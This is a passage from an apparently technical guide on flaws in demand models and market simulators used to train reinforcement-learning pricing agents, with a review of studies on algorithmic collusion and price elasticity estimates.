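Keele and Kelly used simulated data to study this bias in models of political processes, but the same statistics apply here. If the influences missing from a model persist over time, including the previous outcome biases the other coefficients downward. Wilkins (2018) replies in *To Lag or Not to Lag?* that adding further lags of both the outcome and the explanatory variables easily resolves the problem. In the example above, adding last week's price brings the coefficient on this week's price back to −1.

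One way to check a finished simulator is to raise one price and keep it there for many weeks, feeding each week's predicted sales into the next forecast. In the example, the elasticity would settle at −0.31 / (1 − 0.73), or about −1.1. The simulated market would be roughly right in the long run, even though a test that froze last week's sales would give −0.31.

Simulating more weeks won't bring back a response to price that the model never learned. If every product kept the same price throughout the records, last week's sales can predict this week's without using price, so the price coefficient may be close to zero and the coefficient on past sales close to one. The model can only learn the response from data in which prices changed.

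### Inputs calculated from price

Analysts often give a demand model several inputs calculated from price. Hazenberg and colleagues included its logarithm, its square, its ratio to the category average, and combinations of price with the holiday season and the product category. Their elasticity test changed the price while holding the other inputs constant. If it also held these price-based inputs constant, it left out part of the effect of price.

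Trees are especially prone to this. A price, its logarithm and its square put the records in the same order, so a tree can split on any of them with the same result, and the software picks one more or less arbitrarily. If half the splits use the logarithm, a test that changes only the price column will miss roughly half the response.

If the test changes a product's price but freezes the ratio of that price to the category average, it gives a market-level elasticity, which is too weak for a seller that raises its price alone. Suppose a model in logarithms has a coefficient of −0.5 on price and −0.7 on this ratio. When one product in a large category becomes more expensive, the ratio rises too, and the product's elasticity is −1.2. With the ratio frozen, the test gives −0.5, so an elastic product looks inelastic. That figure is correct if every price in the category rises by the same percentage,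 because the ratio then stays the same.

The fix is to change the price in the raw records and rerun all the data preparation. Comparing the resulting demand curve with the one from the frozen test shows how much of the response to price was missing. The simulator also has to recalculate these inputs every week as it runs.

### Weeks without a sale

Suppose a candle sells four units every week at £5. At £10 it sells four units in three weeks out of ten and nothing in the other seven, an average of 1.2 a week. If the records contain only purchases, as the gift retailer's do, the seven weeks without sales are missing. The data then show four units a week at both prices, and demand looks completely unresponsive to price.

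The analyst can add the missing weeks as zeros if the product was in stock and on display. But when there are many zeros, an ordinary regression that treats them like any other number tends to underestimate the effect of price, because sales can't fall below zero however high the price goes.

Ozhegov and Teterina (2018), in *Ensemble Method for Censored Demand Prediction*, examined 800,000 daily records of pasta sales from a Russian grocery chain, about 60% of which showed zero sales. An ordinary regression gave a coefficient of −0.742 on the logarithm of price. A regression that accounted for the zeros gave −1.442 and predicted new data better. The models predict packs rather than percentage changes, so these coefficients are not elasticities, and the comparison is only rough. But Ozhegov and Teterina also compared several machine-learning models, and the average effect of price was again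 significantly weaker in those that did not account for the zeros.

The method uses one model to predict whether a product will sell at all on a given day, and another to predict how many packs it will sell if it does. A simulator can use the same two steps, so that a high price can reduce both the number of days with a sale and the number of packs sold on those days.

### Prices that follow demand

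Shops charge more when they expect strong demand and cut prices when goods are not selling. Economists call such prices endogenous, and their correlation with sales does not measure the effect of price on sales.

Suppose a shop sells 100 mugs a month at £10, and the true elasticity of demand is −2. Demand doubles in December, and the shop raises the price to £11. It sells 165 mugs, fewer than the 200 it would have sold at £10. In the records, the price rises by 10% and sales rise by 65%, so a model that doesn't account for December will estimate that higher prices increase demand.

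Fitted demand can also come out too elastic. If a shop cuts prices for Black Friday, when many people would have come anyway, the extra sales look like a response to the discount. Quantity discounts have a similar effect, and the gift retailer's alone would have made its customers look too responsive. Since the fitted elasticity was still −0.072, either another error outweighed this effect or the customers' response was truly weak. An analyst can reduce the bias from quantity discounts by comparing prices for orders of the same size.

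Machine-learning methods add a bias of their own. To avoid fitting noise, they shrink the influence of their inputs, a practice called regularisation. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, note that this improves forecasts but distorts the estimated effect of a discount. They work at Zalando, and their repair is a version of double machine learning, which separates the price changes that circumstances explain from those they don't:

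1. One neural network predicts sales without using the coming discount.
2. Another predicts the discount itself from the same information.
3. A third estimates the elasticity by comparing the errors of the other two, that is, by looking at whether sales beat the forecast when the discount was larger than predicted.

The prediction for any discount d is then

q = q̃ · ((1 − d) / (1 − d̃))^ε

where q̃ and d̃ are the sales and discount predicted in the first two steps. Suppose the networks predict a 20% discount and sales of 100, and the elasticity is −2. Selling at full price means a price 25% higher than predicted, so sales would be 100 × 1.25^−2, or 64.

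Schultz and colleagues tested the method on about 4,500 simulated fashion articles whose true price effects they knew. The simulated seller cut prices when stock was selling too slowly, so low prices tended to coincide with weak demand. They compared three models: an ordinary transformer (a type of neural network) that takes the discount as an input, the full method, and the same method without the network that predicts the discount. The table gives the average absolute errors.

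| Model | Sales, old pricing rule | Sales, new discounts | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Double machine learning | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| Without the discount prediction | 11.0 | 20.5 | 89.1 |

The models differ little on a conventional accuracy test, which uses the old pricing rule. The version without the discount prediction scores slightly better than the ordinary transformer, although its error in estimating the effect of price is almost twice as large.

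They also devised a check that works on real data. Cyber week brings unusually deep discounts, so they removed earlier cyber weeks from the training data and tested the models' predictions for the next one. For 2022, removing them raised the transformer's error from 54.7 to 80.0, while double machine learning's error rose only from 60.0 to 61.5. The results for 2020 were similar, but in 2019 the two models did about equally well without the earlier cyber weeks. Other retailers could run the same test with any period of unusual prices.

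*Pricing Engine* (Goldman and Quistorff, 2018) provides a Python package for applying double machine learning to records that follow many products over time. The method needs price changes that the available information does not explain. If a shop's prices follow the calendar exactly, there are no such changes to learn from. Even when there are, unrecorded causes such as an advertising campaign can still bias the result.

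Another repair is to use an instrument, something that changes the price but has no other effect on demand. A supplier's cost increase can serve as one. If it leads a shop to raise some prices by 10% and sales of those products fall by 18% relative to the rest, the estimated elasticity is −1.8. However, the cost increase often affects rival shops too, and if they all raise their prices together, the estimate is closer to the market-level elasticity than to the shop's own.

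Randomising prices, as the South African lender did with its interest rates, removes the bias most directly, but live trials are expensive. Even a small trial can be useful, though, because an analyst can compare its result with the elasticity in the demand model.

### Rivals' prices

If a customer stops buying mugs after a price rise, the shop's own records can't show whether she found a cheaper seller or gave up on mugs. Anyone who uses one shop's records to simulate a market with several sellers therefore has to assume how customers move between shops.

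Leaving out rivals' prices can also bias the seller's own elasticity. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, analysed two sellers whose sales d depend on their own price p and the rival's price p′:

d = α − βp + γp′

Each seller treats its rival's effect on demand as noise. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues work out what slope such a seller finds when it fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the two prices have always moved independently, it finds the correct slope, β. But if they have always been equal, p′ can be replaced by p, which gives d = α − (β − γ)p, and the seller finds a slope of only β − γ. This is because whenever it raised its price, the rival did too, so few customers had a reason to switch. The paper's abstract describes this as overestimating price sensitivity, but the appendix shows that the estimate is lower in absolute value.

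In their main simulation, α is 0.48, β is 0.9, γ is 0.6 and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.40, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 0.80. At 0.40, a seller's true elasticity is −1, which is where profit is highest for a seller without costs. But if the two firms' prices have always moved together, the estimated elasticity is −0.33, so raising the price looks profitable. The estimate reaches −1 only at 0.80, where the true elasticity is −3. A seller that cut its price from 0.80 to 0.53 on its own would earn a third more, but it can't learn this from data in which the prices always moved together.

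Hansen and colleagues tested whether independent sellers end up changing prices together. Each of two sellers chose among 91 prices using an algorithm that favours prices with high average profit or few previous trials. When random noise could move a round's profit by up to 10 in either direction, the typical price after two million rounds was 0.47. When noise could move profit by at most 0.1, which is still large next to the 0.14 that a seller earns at the competitive price, the typical price was 0.75. With less noise, the two algorithms reacted to similar results in similar ways, and their trials became synchronised. With a different algorithm that occasionally tried a random price, prices stayed near the competitive level regardless of the noise.

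Real prices sometimes move together as well. Hansen and colleagues examined the two top sellers of 830 products on Amazon and found that the correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered around 0 and 1. The bias could therefore be severe for some products and absent for others.

Starting with independent random prices does not always keep fitted demand from coming out too flat. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied sellers that first try random prices, then repeatedly fit a demand line to their own history and charge the price it recommends. If all the sellers start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, they later adjust them in the same direction. Their prices then stay correlated and end up above the competitive level. If all the sellers start from the same average price, below the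 competitive level, prices can eventually reach the monopoly level. Baek and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations based on the Boston rental market.

According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), several studies of algorithmic collusion let sellers ignore their rivals' prices without formally discussing this modelling choice.

Someone building a simulator risks confusing these two elasticities. If the three mug sellers had always changed their prices together, the records of any one of them would show the market-level elasticity of about −0.5 instead of its own −3. The builder can test for this by raising one seller's price in the simulator while holding the others still, then raising all the prices together. The seller should lose a much larger share of its sales when only its own price rises.

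The best fix is to collect rivals' prices and include them in the demand model, and to check that they sometimes moved separately from the seller's own. If they never did, even complete price records cannot separate the effect of the seller's price from the effect of its rivals' prices, and an estimate of how readily customers switch sellers has to come from an experiment or another market. Without such an estimate, the builder can run the simulator with several assumed rates of switching and report how much the agents' prices depend on them.

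## Other simulator assumptions that reward high prices

A simulator can have a realistic price elasticity and still make absurdly high prices profitable, because the most profitable price also depends on how shoppers search, what the goods cost, whose profit an agent maximizes and whether new sellers can enter.

### Shoppers who cannot walk away

In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024), Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues placed learning firms in a simulated economy with 1,000 workers and 100 firms that sell consumer goods. In each period, every household sets a budget from its income and savings, visits z randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest first. If that firm runs out before the household has spent its budget, the household goes on to the next cheapest.

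Most firms follow a fixed rule that nudges their price towards the market average or their output towards recent demand. The learning firms use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for every action in every situation. They choose both a price and an amount to produce, and their reward is their profit, with a penalty for bankruptcy. They learned three strategies:

- With two visits per household, a single learning firm produced very little and sold it at "skyrocketing prices". Brusatin and colleagues call this market power.
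- With five visits, a single learning firm kept its price just below its competitors' and sold large quantities, which they call dumping.
- With five visits and three or more learning firms using the same table, the firms sold moderate amounts at about the market price. Brusatin and colleagues call this perfect competition, though they admit that this stretches the term.

The strategy switches from the first to the second at about three visits, though exactly three visits is listed under both strategies in the paper's text.

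Brusatin and colleagues attribute the high prices to the small number of firms that each household can visit, which lets a firm charge any price and still find buyers. This limit is partly realistic, because real shoppers don't compare every shop either. But as the paper describes the buying rule, households also have no maximum price, and high prices don't make them visit another firm or save their money for the next period.

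A household that always spends its full £100 budget buys 20 units at £5 or one unit at £100. Its elasticity is exactly −1, so there is no finite best price.

The number of visits matters because an expensive firm sells only to households that find their cheaper options sold out. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of being sold out when a household arrives. Then 30% of the expensive firm's visitors have nowhere else to buy if households make two visits, 9% if they make three, and 0.8% if they make five. With 1,000 households and 100 firms, the expensive firm gets six such visitors per period at two visits, about three at three visits, and fewer than one at five. This would explain why the strategy changes so abruptly.

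With five visits and 15 or more learning firms, each with its own table, some firms went back to very high prices. This might be because the cheaper firms sold out more often, which would make some households captive again, but the paper does not report how often they sold out.

One way to check for captive shoppers is to raise one firm's price to 10 and then 100 times the average, keep the other firms' prices fixed, and plot the firm's revenue. If revenue levels off instead of falling to zero, some shoppers can't refuse to buy. The next step is to give households a maximum price they will pay and retrain the pricing agents. If the firm stops charging extreme prices even though households still visit only two firms, limited search alone was not enough to sustain those prices.

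### Costs that rise with the price

In the three-seller simulator, Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma sets the unit cost at 70% of the selling price. If a seller raises a mug's price from £10 to £13, its cost therefore rises from £7 to £9.10, as if the supplier had noticed. Profit is always 30% of revenue:

π = (p − 0.7p)·Q = 0.3·p·Q

dπ/dp = 0.3·Q·(1 + ε)

With a fixed percentage margin, the slope is zero where ε = −1, so the agent looks for the price that maximises revenue. With a fixed unit cost, the best price is always higher, where demand is elastic. In the straight-line shop, the best price is £12.50, but an agent that assumes a fixed percentage margin would choose £10.

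The error can be much worse. Suppose a shop sells 100 mugs at a reference price of £10, each mug really costs the shop £7, and the elasticity is −2 at every price. The simulator allows prices up to 30% above or below the reference price.

| Price | Mugs sold | Profit, cost fixed at £7 | Profit, cost at 70% of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7 | 204 | £0 | £429 |
| £10 | 100 | £300 | £300 |
| £13 | 59 | £355 | £231 |

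The agent would choose the floor, where the real shop makes nothing. So when demand is elastic, this assumption rewards prices that are too low. When demand is inelastic, the agent goes to the ceiling, as it would with a fixed cost. It chooses a price between the floor and the ceiling only if the elasticity passes through −1 inside the 30% band.

Agents with a fixed percentage margin also can't lose money on a sale, because their cost falls when they cut the price. But the algorithm MASAC ended with a slightly negative average profit. The paper suggests that overly aggressive pricing led to sustained losses, which can't happen if the margin is fixed. The simulation may include another cost or a rescaling of profits that the paper doesn't mention, or some simulated sales may have been negative.

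The simulator can produce negative sales because it adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 730 units to demand. The paper says that it limits extreme noise but doesn't explain how it handles negative sales. Replacing them with zero would fix this but create another loophole. When the demand model predicts zero sales, positive noise would still produce an average of about 290 sales a month, whatever the price. A builder can check for this by setting a price at which predicted demand is zero and averaging the simulated sales over many draws.

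The cost error is easier to find, because it makes the unit cost in the logs move when the price changes. If supplier invoices are not available, 70% of the reference price is a better estimate of unit cost than 70% of the agent's price.

### Competitors who share a reward

Some training methods give every agent the average profit of all the sellers. This turns competitors into branches of one firm.

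If one seller in the mug market raises its price from £10 to £11 and its two rivals don't, its profit falls from £500 to £420. The rivals gain 25 customers between them, and their combined profit rises from £1,000 to £1,125. The average profit of the three sellers, which is the agent's reward, therefore rises from £500 to £515. A price rise that costs a real seller £80 increases the agent's reward by £15, because the customers who switch to a rival still count towards the average and only the five who buy nothing are lost.

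*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) defines perfect collusion as the outcome that maximises the sellers' combined profit. Agents rewarded with the sellers' average profit are trained towards this same outcome, since dividing by the number of sellers doesn't change which prices are best. This may partly explain why QMIX, whose agents share a reward, earned so much in Hazenberg and colleagues' market.

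The three-seller study gives two objectives, the sellers' average profit and each seller's own profit. The difference could be large because the simulator divides customers among sellers with a formula that is very sensitive to price. If the formula uses prices relative to the reference price, a seller that charges 10% more than its two rivals loses about half its customers. With profit fixed at 30% of revenue, sellers maximizing their own profit would undercut one another down to the price floor, which is £7 for a £10 mug. If total demand is inelastic, sellers maximizing average profit would raise the price to the ceiling of £13.

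The study's most profitable algorithm, MAPPO, trains its agents with a shared value function. It earned 47% more than agents trained separately, but raising prices from the floor to the ceiling could increase profits by much more than that. If the value function learned from average profits, some of MAPPO's lead may come from the sellers no longer competing.

Sharing other parts of the training does not have this effect by itself. A MADDPG critic can take every agent's actions as input and still evaluate each agent on its own profit. In Brusatin and colleagues' economy, firms that shared a table but were each rewarded for their own profit earned less in total than firms with separate tables.

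Increasing a rival's profit in the code, while leaving the agent's own sales and costs unchanged, directly tests whether the agents share a reward. If the agent's reward changes, the agents are not competitors. Retraining each agent on its own profit then shows how much of the price increase came from the shared reward.

### No exit and no entry

Many simulators divide demand between two sellers with a version of the logit formula:

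Q₁ = e^(μ(a − p₁)) / (e^(μ(a − p₁)) + e^(μ(a − p₂)) + e^(μa₀))

Here Q₁ is the first seller's share of shoppers, a is the appeal of either product, and μ is the shoppers' sensitivity to price. The last term is the outside option, where a₀ is the appeal of buying from neither seller. Without that term, the two shares always add up to one, so both sellers could add £1,000 to their prices and each would keep half the market.

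*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) gives the two prices that researchers use as benchmarks when there is no outside option. With a unit cost of c, the competitive price is c + 2/μ, because a seller that raises its price alone still loses customers to the other. The price that maximises joint profit is infinite.

This makes the missing outside option easy to overlook. In the market that most studies of simulated collusion use, the unit cost is 1, μ is 4 in this notation, and the outside option is present. The competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price is 1.92. Removing the outside option raises the competitive price only to 1.50, so tests with competing sellers would give much the same results. The error appears only when the sellers raise their prices together, so the way to test for it is to multiply every seller's price by 10 and see whether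 total sales collapse.

In the three-seller study, the formula that divides customers among the sellers also has no option to buy nothing. Only the separate model of total demand can reduce the number of buyers when prices rise, so if demand in that model falls too little, the sellers lose almost no sales by raising prices together.

New sellers usually can't enter simulated markets. Real mug sellers who charged £100 for a £5 mug would soon attract competitors, but in a simulator with a fixed set of rivals, the agents can keep the whole gain until the episode ends. A simple test is to add a seller that follows a fixed rule, entering after margins have been high for some time and charging a little above cost. The builder should run the test with the trained policies unchanged and again with the agents still learning, since incumbents might respond by cutting prices.

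Simulating too few sellers can also favor high prices. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), most simulations of learning sellers have only two, although theory and laboratory experiments indicate that more firms make collusion harder. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) describes a study by Hettich in which the extra profits essentially disappeared with ten sellers. Researchers should therefore rerun a two-seller simulation with more sellers before applying its results to an online marketplace.

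### Customers created by a rival's low price

In *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024), three learning sellers sometimes earned more together than a monopolist could. Each unit costs the sellers 1. The market buys 99 units at a price of 1.01 and 50 at the monopoly price of 1.50, which earns the monopolist 25. In one version of the market, cheaper sellers get more customers but expensive ones still get some.

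The paper gives an example in which one seller charges 1.01 and the other two charge 1.75. Their profits are 0.66, 12.46 and 12.46, or 25.58 in total. The published formula uses a fixed number of consumers, which would give different profits. The reported profits fit a rule in which the lowest price sets total sales, here 99 units, and the simulator divides those sales among all three sellers. Under this rule, some customers attracted by the low price have to pay 1.75. The two expensive sellers together sell about 33 units at that price, although the demand curve allows only 25.

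Under this rule, prices of 1.30, 1.75 and 1.75 would earn about 34, over a third more than the monopolist earns, so the agents had not found the most profitable version of the strategy. Schlechtinger and colleagues write that the strategy "exploits the boundaries set by the simulation", but they expect the broad strategies to apply in real markets. Sellers in a real market might well take turns charging a low price, but they could not sell more units at 1.75 than people are willing to buy.

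Profits above the monopoly level can be a sign that the simulator is adding demand beyond its demand curve. They can also be legitimate if sellers charge different prices to customers who value the product differently, so the builder should also count the units sold at or above each price. If that count exceeds what the demand curve allows at that price, the simulator is adding demand.

### Exploiting shoppers or coordinating with rivals

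High prices will fail in a real shop if they depend on simulated shoppers who can't refuse to buy, but may still work if they depend on coordination with rivals. To tell the two cases apart, a builder can hold the rivals' prices at ordinary levels and calculate one seller's profit at every price it might charge.

If the agent's best price is still at the ceiling, it can profit from that price without its rivals' help, so the demand side of the simulator is the place to look. Brusatin and colleagues' single learning firm is an example, since the other 99 firms followed their ordinary rules. If the best price is ordinary but agents trained together charge much more, the cause is how they affect one another. This would be true of the mug sellers, because none of them can profitably charge £11 alone.

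Some strategies exploit a flaw in the simulator but work only if sellers coordinate. Schlechtinger and colleagues' sellers, for example, had to coordinate to exploit the rule for dividing sales, so holding rivals' prices constant could hide the loophole. The test of total sales, in which all prices move, is therefore also needed.

Agents may not have learned to collude even when their effect on one another explains the high prices. Pai and colleagues point out that economists use "collusion" only for strategies that make a price cut unprofitable by punishing it. Agents may also charge high prices because they share a reward, or because they stopped learning before they discovered that a lower price would earn more.

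### What simulated collusion depends on

The best-known evidence for learned collusion comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Q-learning sellers that competed repeatedly consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. In the basic version, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price each had charged. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by renewed cooperation. They reported that the result held with unequal costs or demand, different numbers of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

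Later studies have reproduced the high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, and prices settled on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A large part of this effect depended on the coarse grid of 15 prices. With the same amount of training, the figure fell to 33% when they divided the price range into 50 prices, and to 23% with 200.

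They also disputed the claim that sellers punish price cuts. After training, they switched learning off and forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, as it did when the other seller cut its price. In 89% of pairs, prices always returned to the same pattern wherever they started, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence of why the sellers went back.

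The rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But the sellers had never found a profitable way to cut prices that did exist. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each seller's trained rival, it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

Finally, they paired sellers that had trained with different rivals. Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level, so the high prices depended on each seller meeting the rival it had trained with. In a market where competitors come and go or update their software, trained policies would mostly lose their advantage, at least until they learned again. Calvano and colleagues had found that profits fell similarly when sellers were matched with new rivals, then partly recovered as learning continued.

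*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. One objection to the early results was that Q-learning needed about a million periods, which is 114 years if prices change every hour. Frick used soft actor-critic, a newer method in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. Some pairs of agents learned to keep prices high within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable, and in the rest it gained at most about 1%.

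Frick avothe problem of coarse grids by using continuous prices. However, Frick tested one-period price cuts, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider too weak a test, and 41% of these cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The share of unprofitable cuts therefore can't establish collusion by itself, so Frick also examined how sellers responded to the cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only Q-learning with tables, so their results don't show what Frick's neural networks learned. Frick also made the usual simplifying assumptions of two identical sellers, no randomness in demand, no capacity limits, and no entry or exit.

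The choice of algorithm can affect prices even in the same market. Nisan and Zerah prove that sellers end up close to the competitive price if they learn to avoid prices that have almost always earned less than some alternative. Several standard algorithms do this, but Q-learning doesn't, because it will accept a lower profit now for a higher one later. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that real pricing software commonly does. In the comparison by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, Pai and colleagues found that newer methods based on neural networks usually led to competitive prices or unstable cycles.

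Some algorithms have no memory of earlier prices, so they can't punish a rival for cutting its price, yet they sometimes keep prices high. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) treats this as "spurious" collusion and counts at least three phenomena that researchers have called algorithmic collusion.

More realistic demand does not always remove the high prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* observes that most theoretical work on the subject leaves out randomness in demand or payoffs. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) added changes in demand that the sellers could see, and Q-learning agents still kept prices above the competitive level. They lowered prices when demand was strong, which is when undercutting a rival is most tempting, and kept them fairly high when it was weak. This pattern did not hold when only one seller could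 see the changes.

Friedrich and colleagues made the market more realistic in another way, by giving two sellers a fixed stock to sell in 20 periods, like airlines selling seats on a flight. In theory, rational sellers should compete in every period, because nobody can punish a price cut made in the last period, which removes the reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the start. The trained agents still earned more than the competitive profit. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, PPO, a method that adjusts the policy in small steps, reached 0.43, and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, reached 0.23. Smaller stocks made the agents more competitive, and DQN sellers cut their prices near the end of the episode.

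Friedrich and colleagues interpret the agents' responses to price cuts as reward and punishment. Pai and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak, because a seller forced to cut its price broke even and its rival lost only 0.2% of its profit over the episode.

The same study shows that high prices can be competitive. Limited stock raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, because a seller that can't serve many more customers gains little by undercutting. Anyone who compared these sellers' prices with the competitive price for unlimited stock would mistake the effect of scarcity for collusion, so the benchmark has to include every limit the agents face.

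Some evidence from real markets is consistent with the collusion seen in simulators. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits coordination much better than captive drivers, because a station with captive drivers could have raised its margin alone. The pattern does not show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts. According to Frick's account of the same study, the rise took a couple of years.

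## Is inelastic demand an error or a fact about shoppers?

A simulator whose shoppers barely react to price may be badly built, or it may be accurate. Most published estimates put the elasticity of a single product near −2, but when an American supermarket chain set hundreds of thousands of prices at random, the average elasticity was −0.34. A seller that raises its price by 10% loses about 9% of its revenue if the elasticity is −2, and gains about 6% if it is −0.34.

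Neither figure is close to the −0.072 in Hazenberg and colleagues' simulator, but the second suggests that inelastic demand in a simulator may not always be a mistake.

### The usual estimates

*New empirical generalizations on the determinants of price elasticity* (Bijmolt, van Heerde and Pieters, 2005) pooled 1,851 price elasticities from 81 studies and found an average of −2.62. Correcting for endogenous prices made the estimated response much stronger, as expected if shops charge more when demand is strong.

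*Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin, 2019) estimated elasticities for 2,000 leading brands, store by store, from American scanner data (sales recorded at the till). The median was −1.93, and 70.6% of the estimates were elastic, meaning below −1. But 5% were below −6.6, and another 5% were above +2, which would mean that people buy much more of a product when its price rises. Each estimate rests on at most 156 weeks of sales, so a lot of this spread must be noise. A second method, which pulls the least certain estimates towards the average, left the median almost unchanged and raised the elastic share to 74.9%. About a quarter of the estimates were still above −1, so inelastic products are not rare even in the conventional evidence.

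Demand for a whole category of goods usually responds less to price than demand for a single brand, since shoppers can switch between brands. The eCampusOntario textbook chapter *6.2 Determinants of Elasticity of Demand* lists price elasticities of −0.59 for beef, −0.70 for soft drinks and −0.35 for petrol. These are market-level figures, so they understate how much demand for any one of several competing sellers responds to that seller's price.

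Elasticities may also change over the years. Bijmolt and colleagues found that the response of sales to price had grown stronger over four decades. More recent studies mostly find the opposite. Brand (2021) found that the median elasticity in nine American food categories weakened by 25% between 2006 and 2017, probably in part because shops now stock more products that suit particular tastes. Döpper, MacKay and colleagues (2025), in *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences*, also found that American consumers became less sensitive to price in more than 100 product categories between 2006 and 2019. Todoroki and Otaka (2026), in *Unveiling Demand Function Dynamics*, link a similar recent decline in Japan to the growing number of women in paid work. But Rosenthal-Kay, Traina and Tran (2024), in *Several Million Demand Elasticities*, found no trend in over nine million estimates.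 A fall of 25% would only take an elasticity of −2.6 to about −2, so the trend alone does not make demand inelastic.

The choice of method can affect elasticity estimates more than the trend does. Datta's *How Researcher Analytical Choices Impact Price Elasticity Estimates* describes a project in which 156 research teams estimated brand elasticities for 68 meat substitutes from the same data and got considerably different results. Some methods also rely on assumptions that partly determine the estimate. Döpper and colleagues, for instance, assume firms set prices to maximise profit, so their method is unlikely to find much inelastic demand even where it exists.

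### A supermarket chain that set prices at random

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) needed no such assumption in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, because they had random prices. They worked with a grocery chain in the American Midwest and a Silicon Valley pricing company. The chain tried 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 test stores over 35 weeks, from July 2019 to March 2020. The products were spreads, sweets, pasta, pasta sauce, paper tissues and several kinds of cheese. Another 34 stores, in a different area, set prices as usual and served as controls.

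For each product in each test store, the pricing company multiplied the last regular price by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. At each later review, it either kept the price or multiplied it by another random number in that range. In the first 11 weeks, a price had a 64% chance of changing at each review. After that, the chance was 38.5%, so prices lasted longer, and more of them were very high or very low.

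Bray and colleagues estimated each product's elasticity separately and averaged the results. For the test stores during the experiment, they used only the part of each price that came from the random draws. They left out 2020 sales to keep the pandemic from affecting the comparison.

| Average elasticity | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 34 control stores | −1.63 | −1.97 |
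| 82 test stores | −2.05 | −0.34 |

Before the experiment, demand looked elastic in both groups of stores. When random prices replaced the usual ones, the estimated elasticity shrank to a sixth in the test stores and grew slightly in the control stores. The shoppers were much the same as before, so Bray and colleagues conclude that the ordinary elasticity estimates are wrong by about 2.

Promotions account for a good part of the difference between the ordinary and experimental estimates. Before the experiment, 93% of price changes were temporary promotions, some of them advertised. When Bray and colleagues separated the effect of being on promotion from the effect of the price itself, the ordinary estimates weakened to between −1.03 and −1.17. The experimental estimate barely moved, at −0.32, and the gap between the two methods fell from 2.05 to 0.89. A demand model that doesn't separate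 these effects treats the effect of an advertisement as a response to price. An agent trained on it may learn to cut prices without advertising, because the model predicts extra sales that only the advertisement would have brought.

The difference between test and control stores appeared in all nine product categories, though for paper tissues it was only 0.25. Results for individual products varied more. Depending on the period, test stores had significantly weaker elasticities for 37% to 47% of products and significantly stronger ones for 9%.

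Bray and colleagues tried many ways of closing the gap, but none worked. They compared only the weeks just before and after a price change, allowed for shoppers who stock up during promotions, and controlled for the prices of competing products in the same store. They also tried the usual instruments, including the chain's prices in distant stores and the price a week earlier. Wholesale prices, which ought to be among the best instruments, were hardly usable because they had a reasonably close positive link with the shelf price for only 35 of the 409 products.

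They cannot fully explain the error in the ordinary estimates. One possibility is that shops cut prices just when shoppers become more sensitive to them. Another is that shops accompany price cuts with changes that the data do not show, such as moving a product to eye level. Hitsch and colleagues had argued that endogeneity was unlikely to be serious, since managers would have to foresee local swings in demand and reprice every week to match. That is a good reason to doubt that managers set prices in response to demand, but it does not rule out the chain raising demand itself by giving discounted products a better shelf.

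Older evidence also suggests that shoppers respond weakly to price. In a 1994 store experiment that Bray and colleagues describe, Hoch and two co-authors changed the prices of whole categories and found an elasticity of about −0.33, while ordinary sales data suggested −1.06. Other researchers told Bray and colleagues that they had thrown away analyses that found inelastic demand because these would be hard to publish. If this is common, the published average of −2.62 overstates how strongly shoppers respond, though nobody knows by how much.

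### The margin puzzle

In 2026, two evaluators assessed the study for The Unjournal's set of public reviews, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. One of them, Lars Roemheld, who has worked on pricing in industry, gave the study's main claim only about a 10% chance of being right.

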